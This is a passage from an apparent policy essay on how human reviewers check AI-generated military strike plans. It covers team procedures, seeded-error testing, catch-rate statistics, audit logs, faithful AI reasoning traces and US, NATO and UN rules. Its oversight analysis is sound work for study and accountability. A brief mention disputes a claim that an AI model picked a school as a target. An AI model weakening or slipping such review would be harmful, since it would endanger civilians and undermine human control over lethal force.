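| Reviewer | What they see | What they could catch | What they take on trust |
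|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Live footage, older pictures and their dates | Families beside the lorry | That no important feed is missing |
| Weapons specialist | Target type, position, weather and weapon data | A weapon that cannot see through cloud | The label on the vehicle |
| Lawyer | Target brief and estimate of civilian harm | Harm out of proportion to the military gain | The label and the figures behind the estimate |
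| Commander | Map, summary and three approvals | A strike that does not serve the aim | Nearly everything above |

If all four members of the cell could examine the footage independently, and each missed 30% of wrong labels, all four would miss a given wrong label less than 1% of the time. But only the analyst sees the footage, so the cell misses 30% of wrong labels, however conscientious and skilled the other three are.

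The commander is most likely to misjudge this, because the summary shows three approvals but not which reviewers looked at the lorry. Having the lawyer also open the footage would reduce the share of wrong labels that get through to 9% if the two reviewers' misses were independent, or to 19.5% if their misses correlated at 0.5. This second check of the footage would reduce the error more than several further approvals based on the summary.

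Some military crews share a view of the target. Bakx (2010), in *Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration*, suggests that Apache helicopters benefit from "social redundancy" because each has two pilots, which matters when enemy troops are hard to recognise. A cell whose members work from different summaries lacks that advantage unless someone deliberately creates it.

### Remedies for team review

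The experiments support some ways of organising a team more than others:

| Remedy | What it should change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checks before discussion | Earlier approvals cannot sway later reviewers | Mixed; **tested only outside the military** |
| Different data | Reviewers miss fewer of the same plans | Not tested in the experiments above |
| Divided questions | Everyone knows which check is theirs | Not tested in the experiments above |
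| A named dissenter | Somebody looks for reasons to refuse | Not tested in the experiments above |
| Personal sign-off on a stated item | Each person answers for a particular check | Indirect, from feedback and accountability; **tested only outside the military** |

Cymek tested separate checks by having people search for a rare letter in images made to resemble mammograms. In the first experiment, with 60 people in the analysis, the partners in each pair did not see each other's marks. People in pairs searched as thoroughly as people working alone, who found 40% of the targets. Together, the partners found 71%, close to the 73% expected if their misses were independent, given how many targets each found.

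In the second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first. These marks were complete until the last quarter, when they omitted all nine targets. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, significantly less than the 8.9 seconds first inspectors spent, but not significantly less than the 7.6 seconds people working alone spent. In the last quarter, the pairs together found 67% of the targets, compared with 70% for the pairs in the first experiment. Second inspectors who saw marks also raised fewer false alarms than people working alone.

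Hiding the first result had no clear advantage in that task, but it did in an earlier experiment that Cymek describes, where people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other jobs. Second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's results made much less effort, while those who did not see them made as much effort as people working alone. A headquarters is more like the chemical task because its staff have other work, so it seems sensible to hide earlier approvals until each reviewer has recorded a judgment. Pairs in the chemical experiment still found more defects than individuals, whether or not the second inspector saw the first one's results, so a second check can be worth having despite some loafing.

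If four reviewers receive 180 plans an hour and two must check each plan separately, each reviewer has 32 seconds per plan instead of 64. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a reviewer catches 40% of wrong plans in 64 seconds but only about 20% in half that time. Two independent reviewers would then catch about 36%, slightly less than one reviewer with 64 seconds. A second check therefore makes more sense for the riskiest plans than for all of them.

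Separate checks also do not remove a shared source of error. Cymek's inspectors in the first experiment worked without machine recommendations, which may be why their misses were nearly independent. If two officers separately consult the same outdated database, their errors are not independent. Giving them different data addresses this problem directly. One could identify the vehicle from live footage without seeing the software's label, while the other checked the day's reports for a new clinic. They would then have to compare their answers, because each might hold only part of the evidence against the plan.

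Dividing the questions keeps anyone from skipping a check because they think a colleague is doing it, but each question then gets only one check. If the analyst alone is responsible for identity and misses 30% of wrong labels, the cell as a whole also misses 30%, which is no improvement. It would be better to give two people the question where a mistake would do the most harm, and to leave the weapon's range to one specialist and the software.

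A named dissenter has the job of arguing against the plan, similar to the work of the Pentagon's red teams. In the earlier model of gradual evidence, a dissenter who ignored the machine's recommendation would approve about 2% of wrong plans instead of 20%, but would also object to about 17 sound plans in every 1,000 instead of about one. Commanders may stop listening to someone whose objections are often mistaken. A dissenter who sees only the summary also has little basis for objecting.

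Each reviewer should sign off personally, naming the item checked, the evidence and its time. A general "approved" gives the commander very little information, and several people can share responsibility for it without any of them having looked at the vehicle. Reviewers also need to learn afterwards whether they were right, because the participants who stopped loafing expected individual feedback.

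For the three vehicles, the analyst might sign "lorry: people climbing down, live footage, 14:06", the weapons specialist "glide bomb suits launcher; identity not checked", and the lawyer "harm estimate reviewed; footage not opened". The commander would then see one objection based on live footage and two statements that do not contradict it, rather than two approvals and one refusal.

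## Telling a substantive review from a formality

A headquarters that has invested in better displays, explanations and team procedures will want to know whether its reviewers now catch more wrong plans. The approval rate is the easiest number to collect, but it shows very little about this. If 20 of 1,000 plans are wrong, a reviewer who refuses exactly those 20 has the same 98% approval rate as one who refuses 20 plans at random and stops an average of 0.4 wrong plans.

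An example of a commander stopping a wrong plan is also weak evidence that the review is substantive. If 20 of 1,000 plans are wrong, a commander who refuses 20 at random has about a one in three chance of stopping at least one wrong plan, and could later cite that plan to an inspector as proof that the review works.

### Measures of the decisions

Two shares give a much better picture when a headquarters uses them together: the share of wrong plans the reviewer stops, and the share of sound plans the reviewer stops by mistake. Here are four reviewers who each receive 1,000 plans, 20 of them wrong:

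| Reviewer | Wrong plans stopped | Sound plans stopped | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 98% |
| Random | 0.4 of 20 (2%) | 19.6 of 980 (2%) | 98% |
| Steady | 14 of 20 (70%) | 49 of 980 (5%) | 94% |
| Cautious | 18 of 20 (90%) | 196 of 980 (20%) | 79% |

When the two shares are equal, the approval is nominal.

The cautious reviewer stops more wrong plans than the steady one, but is no better at recognising them. Psychologists separate the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to object with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

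d′ = z(share of wrong plans stopped) − z(share of sound plans stopped)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The steady reviewer has a d′ of about 2.2, the cautious one about 2.1 and the random one 0. A commander could therefore get the cautious reviewer's results by telling the steady one to object more often. That would stop another four wrong plans and lose another 147 sound ones. To raise d′, the reviewer needs better evidence, more time or more skill.

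For each kind of fault, a headquarters should separately calculate the share of faulty plans that a reviewer stops. A reviewer who stops 95% of plans with airspace conflicts but only 10% of those with misidentified targets may have a respectable average that hides the weakness most likely to kill civilians.

### Measures of the process

In live operations nobody knows in advance which plans are wrong, so a headquarters also needs measures that do not depend on knowing.

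One way to tell a substantive review from a formality is to compare the time the reviewer spent with the time a check needs. The time needed has to be measured in trials where trained people make the check with no queue of plans waiting. If the fastest of them take 40 seconds to compare the footage of a lorry with its label, an officer who approved the plan after 12 seconds did not make that check. An approval after two minutes doesn't prove that the officer made the check, since the time records only how long the plan was on the screen.

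Measuring the share of necessary data that a reviewer opened before approving has the same limitation. A reviewer who never opened the footage cannot have checked it, but many of the life-support students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to verify it.

A third measure is whether the reviewer's changes improve the plan. Assessors can compare the plan before and after each change, without knowing which version is which, and count how many changes made it better and how many made it worse. Counting changes alone would mislead, because a reviewer can find a real fault and still make the plan worse. In the earlier case of the degraded data link, a reviewer who cancelled weapon B's attack would have done this, leaving more enemy target value intact than the unchanged plan would have.

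Officers will adapt to whatever their superiors measure. If a supervisor praises them for opening files, they will open files without necessarily reading them, and an officer who moves every strike by a minute can appear to be editing plans carefully. A low score on these measures is therefore a good reason to investigate a review, but there is little reason to trust a review because it scored high.

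### Seeded errors

To measure the share of wrong plans stopped, somebody has to know which plans are wrong, and seeded errors provide that knowledge.

If a reviewer catches 35 of 50 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 81% by Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a proportion. If the reviewer catches seven of ten, the estimate is the same, but the interval runs from about 40% to 89%, which is too wide to reliably tell a good reviewer from a poor one. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points takes about 320 seeded errors, so a headquarters will probably have to pool results from several reviewers.

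Seeded errors should also be rare. Experiments on visual search have repeatedly found that people miss more targets when targets seldom appear, so a test in which half the plans are wrong will overstate how well reviewers catch errors. But if 2% of plans contain seeded errors, a test with 50 of them needs 2,500 plans. A reviewer who handles 15 plans an hour would need about 167 hours, or 14 twelve-hour shifts.

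Seeding can also help estimate how many real wrong plans get through, which is otherwise very hard to measure. Software testers have long used the same arithmetic to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. If reviewers catch 70% of the seeded errors and also stop 21 plans that later prove to be wrong, the stream probably contained about 21 / 0.7 = 30 real wrong plans, so about nine went ahead. Across the interval from 56% to 81% for the catch rate, the estimate of how many went ahead ranges from about 5 to 16. The method works only if the seeded errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. An instructor who seeds obvious mistakes will underestimate how many wrong plans get through.

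Airport security uses a version of this called threat image projection. Software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test and whether they passed. Screeners practise spotting objects they would almost never see otherwise, and supervisors can measure how often they catch them. One weakness is that screeners may learn to recognise the images if they work with the same library for long enough.

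A screener who misses the fictional bomb in the airport test does little harm, because the bag contains no real bomb. A seeded engagement plan has real coordinates, so if the reviewer approves it, something else has to stop the weapon. Suppose a headquarters seeds 50 errors a week, its reviewers miss 15 of them, and the block that should stop those plans fails once in 10,000 times. The reviewers would miss 780 errors a year, and the test itself would cause a wrong strike about once every 13 years. Ten such headquarters would together cause one about every 15 months.

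Live seeding could also do less dramatic harm. A reviewer who doubts a seeded plan may redirect a drone to check it, taking the drone away from something real. False data about an invented vehicle may leak into other databases, where staff who don't know about the test will find it. Reviewers may also start to assume that any alarming plan is a test. An officer who believes there is a block after every approval has less reason to be careful.

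Exercises avoid these dangers. A headquarters can take the previous day's real plans, alter a few and give them to a crew on terminals not connected to any weapon. The crew will know it is an exercise and probably try harder, so the share of altered plans it catches is best treated as an upper limit. The estimate becomes more realistic if the exercise runs at the operational pace, at the end of a shift and with the usual incoming messages.

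An audit of real approvals can supplement the exercises. A separate team re-examines a random sample of approved plans, with plenty of time and without seeing the first reviewer's reasons. If the team examines 200 plans and finds none wrongly approved, the true share of wrong approvals could still be as high as about 1.5%, which would be 15 a day at a thousand strikes a day. This upper limit comes from the statistical rule of three, which divides 3 by the sample size.

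### What the records must contain

Suppose the strike on the covered lorry went ahead and killed a family. A record that contains only the officer's name, the time and the word "approved" tells an investigator whom to question, but not whether the officer could have known. To reconstruct what the officer saw, the log would have to contain:

- the plan as it appeared on the screen, with its scores and the alternatives, and which of these the officer could see without clicking;
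- the version of the software and its settings, including any confidence threshold;
- a copy of each piece of data behind the plan, with its date;
- every warning on the screen, and every automatic check that ran and found nothing;
- when the plan arrived, when it would expire and how many others were waiting;
- what the officer opened, for how long, and which colleagues' approvals were already visible;
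- the decision, any changes and the reason.

The data must be saved as copies rather than links. If an officer reviews a plan on Wednesday and staff add a clinic to the database on Thursday, an investigator who follows a link on Friday will see a warning that the officer did not see. The list of checks that found nothing matters because a missing warning can mean either that the software ran the check and found no problem or that it never ran the check. Some Central Command staff reportedly confused the two before the strike on the school at Minab.

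The log must also include plans that the reviewer refused or let lapse. Without those records, nobody can calculate how many sound plans the reviewer stopped.

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that the Pentagon keep logs that preserve readable traces of an AI model's reasoning, so that auditors can examine its output. They also want the Pentagon to require suppliers to ensure that these traces are faithful to how the model reached its answer. A faithful trace would help explain why the software proposed a strike, but it would not show what the officer read. To show that, the log would also have to record the officer's activity.

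### What the rules require

None of the main American, allied or UN texts sets a catch rate, a minimum time or any other measurable standard of review. They also differ in whether they cover planning software.

The main American text is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon updated in 2023. It requires designers to make autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Lyngaas notes that the directive leaves the meaning of "appropriate" open. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that it does not extend to software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. The boundary is somewhat unclear, because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as cueing and prioritising targets for an operator. A planning tool would probably fall under the directive if it were built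 into an air-defence battery, but probably not if it ran on a screen at a headquarters.

The directive may well change. *The Cipher Brief's AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as telling a Senate subcommittee in May 2026 that it "absolutely needs updating". But his examples were interceptors in space and machines that hunt for mines in the Strait of Hormuz, which suggests he wants rules better suited to fast autonomous weapons. He gave no sign of wanting a stricter test of human approval.

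Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to decision support. They want it to name one accountable person for each engagement and to require operators to review each machine-generated target "carefully" at every stage. The naming requirement is easy to verify, but "carefully", like "appropriate", is not, since an officer with 64 seconds per plan can sincerely claim to have been careful.

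The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, is broader and not legally binding. It covers military AI in general, including decision support. Under it, states should train the people who use these systems or approve their use, so that they understand the systems' limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias. A state can meet this provision by running a course, without checking whether its officers then catch more wrong plans.

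NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI include accountability, explainability and traceability, which would support the kind of log described above but do not specify one. British policy from 2022 calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes British targeting doctrine as having a legal adviser consider whether the force could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser consider whether it should. This division usefully makes clear who must consider each question, but not how anyone could tell whether they had done so.

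### The United Nations text

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft from the UN group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons, came closer to addressing review than most official documents. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Under the draft, states "should" take measures to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", test weapons in realistic simulations, and provide understandable interfaces and training. They would also have to maintain internal mechanisms to investigate incidents that may have broken the law. In March 2026, the coalition Stop Killer Robots asked states to go further and discuss where automation bias arises and which measures could prevent it.

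The draft, however, concerns weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. Software that waits for a commander's approval mostly falls outside it, so the clause on automation bias would not protect the review of an engagement plan.

The group adopted its final text by consensus on 4 September 2026. It recommended that the treaty's members use their next review conference to endorse the text and decide how the work should continue, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week.

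Shortly before the adoption, the group's chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function, as another United Nations transcript records. A weapon stays within the definition if people approve only a category of targets and the system picks the individual objects. On that reading, a planning system with a fully automatic mode might count even if its operators normally approve each strike. A system whose operators approve a whole class of drone interceptions in advance would probably count too.

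The final text was weaker than the draft in ways that affect audits. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and that the group removed the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In August, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged states to keep these requirements, along with detailed measures for putting human judgement and control into practice. Human Rights Watch does not list the clause on automation bias among the deletions, but it may still have been removed.

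Delegates also changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original but accepted the new wording because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Turkey stated for the record that it understood the phrase to create no new legal standard and not to require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

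In November, the treaty's members met in Geneva to decide what to do with the text. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* recounts that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "develop". The Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, which 163 states had called for at the UN General Assembly a month before.

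This process is unlikely to produce a numerical standard of review. The members decide by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement, as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports.

| Text | Covers planning software? | Closest requirement | Measurable standard of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Probably only inside a weapon | "Appropriate" human judgment | None |
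| Political Declaration | Yes | Training against automation bias | None, though a state could count courses |
| UN draft, December 2025 | Mostly not | Measures against automation bias | None |
| UN text, September 2026 | Mostly not | Control and human judgment | None |
| NATO principles | Yes | Accountability and traceability | None |
| UK policy | In general terms | Context-appropriate human involvement | None |

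### Whether command responsibility is enough

Officials who see no need for such a standard rely on the commander's existing duties. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that operators and their superiors, not the software, are responsible for using an AI tool lawfully. Russia took a similar position at the UN, arguing that existing law fully applies and that states should choose their own forms of control.

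This position has the advantage of giving a particular person a reason to care about the result. It also lets the law adapt to circumstances, which a fixed number cannot do. A minute may be long enough to review the interception of a missile but not a planned strike on a building. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal adviser to the most senior US military officer, told Lyngaas that an investigation of the Minab strike would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system involved.

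But that question usually comes up after people have died, and only if somebody investigates. Command responsibility also establishes who is accountable for a strike, but not whether the review could have prevented it.

Critics raised this point on 16 September 2026 at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from universities, research institutes and advocacy groups. According to Oliverio, Anna Mysyshyn, who directs the Institute for Innovative Governance, spoke about the approval button, which proves that someone pressed it but not that they controlled the decision. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA spoke about human discernment, and the ethicist Joe Chapa about auditing.

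*How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) makes the stronger claim that the United States and Israel formally give people the power to approve or veto every target, but organise the work in ways that make real control improbable. The reported 20-second reviews in Gaza fit this description. The paper's Minab example is less convincing because it treats it as increasingly certain that the AI model Claude identified the school as a target, which nobody has established.

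The critics are right that an approval button alone doesn't prove a review was substantive, but the reviews may still be substantive. Neither a commander who trusts the reviewers nor a critic who calls them a rubber stamp can know without data on how often reviewers catch flawed plans.

Measuring review would not weaken command responsibility, because a commander who knows that reviewers catch 70% of seeded errors, but only 20% during a surge, can judge much better whether it is reasonable to rely on them. Militaries already set numerical standards for other skills. The US Army, for example, requires a soldier to hit at least 23 of 40 targets to qualify with a rifle.

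An equivalent for reviewers might require a team to stop at least 70% of seeded errors of each important kind, at operational pace, while rejecting no more than 5% of sound plans. A team that caught 35 of 50 errors would not have shown it met the first requirement, because its true rate could be as low as 56%. It would have to catch 42 for the lower end of the confidence interval to pass 70%. The 70% figure is only an illustration, and a commander might reasonably demand far more for strikes in towns.

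Officials could object that published figures would help an enemy learn how to get bad targets through, and that crews would train for the test. These are good reasons to keep the details secret and change the seeded errors often, but weaker reasons not to measure how reviewers perform. In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) propose that members question defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. In a closed session, a member could ask how many plans with seeded errors the military gave its reviewers last year, and how many of those they approved.
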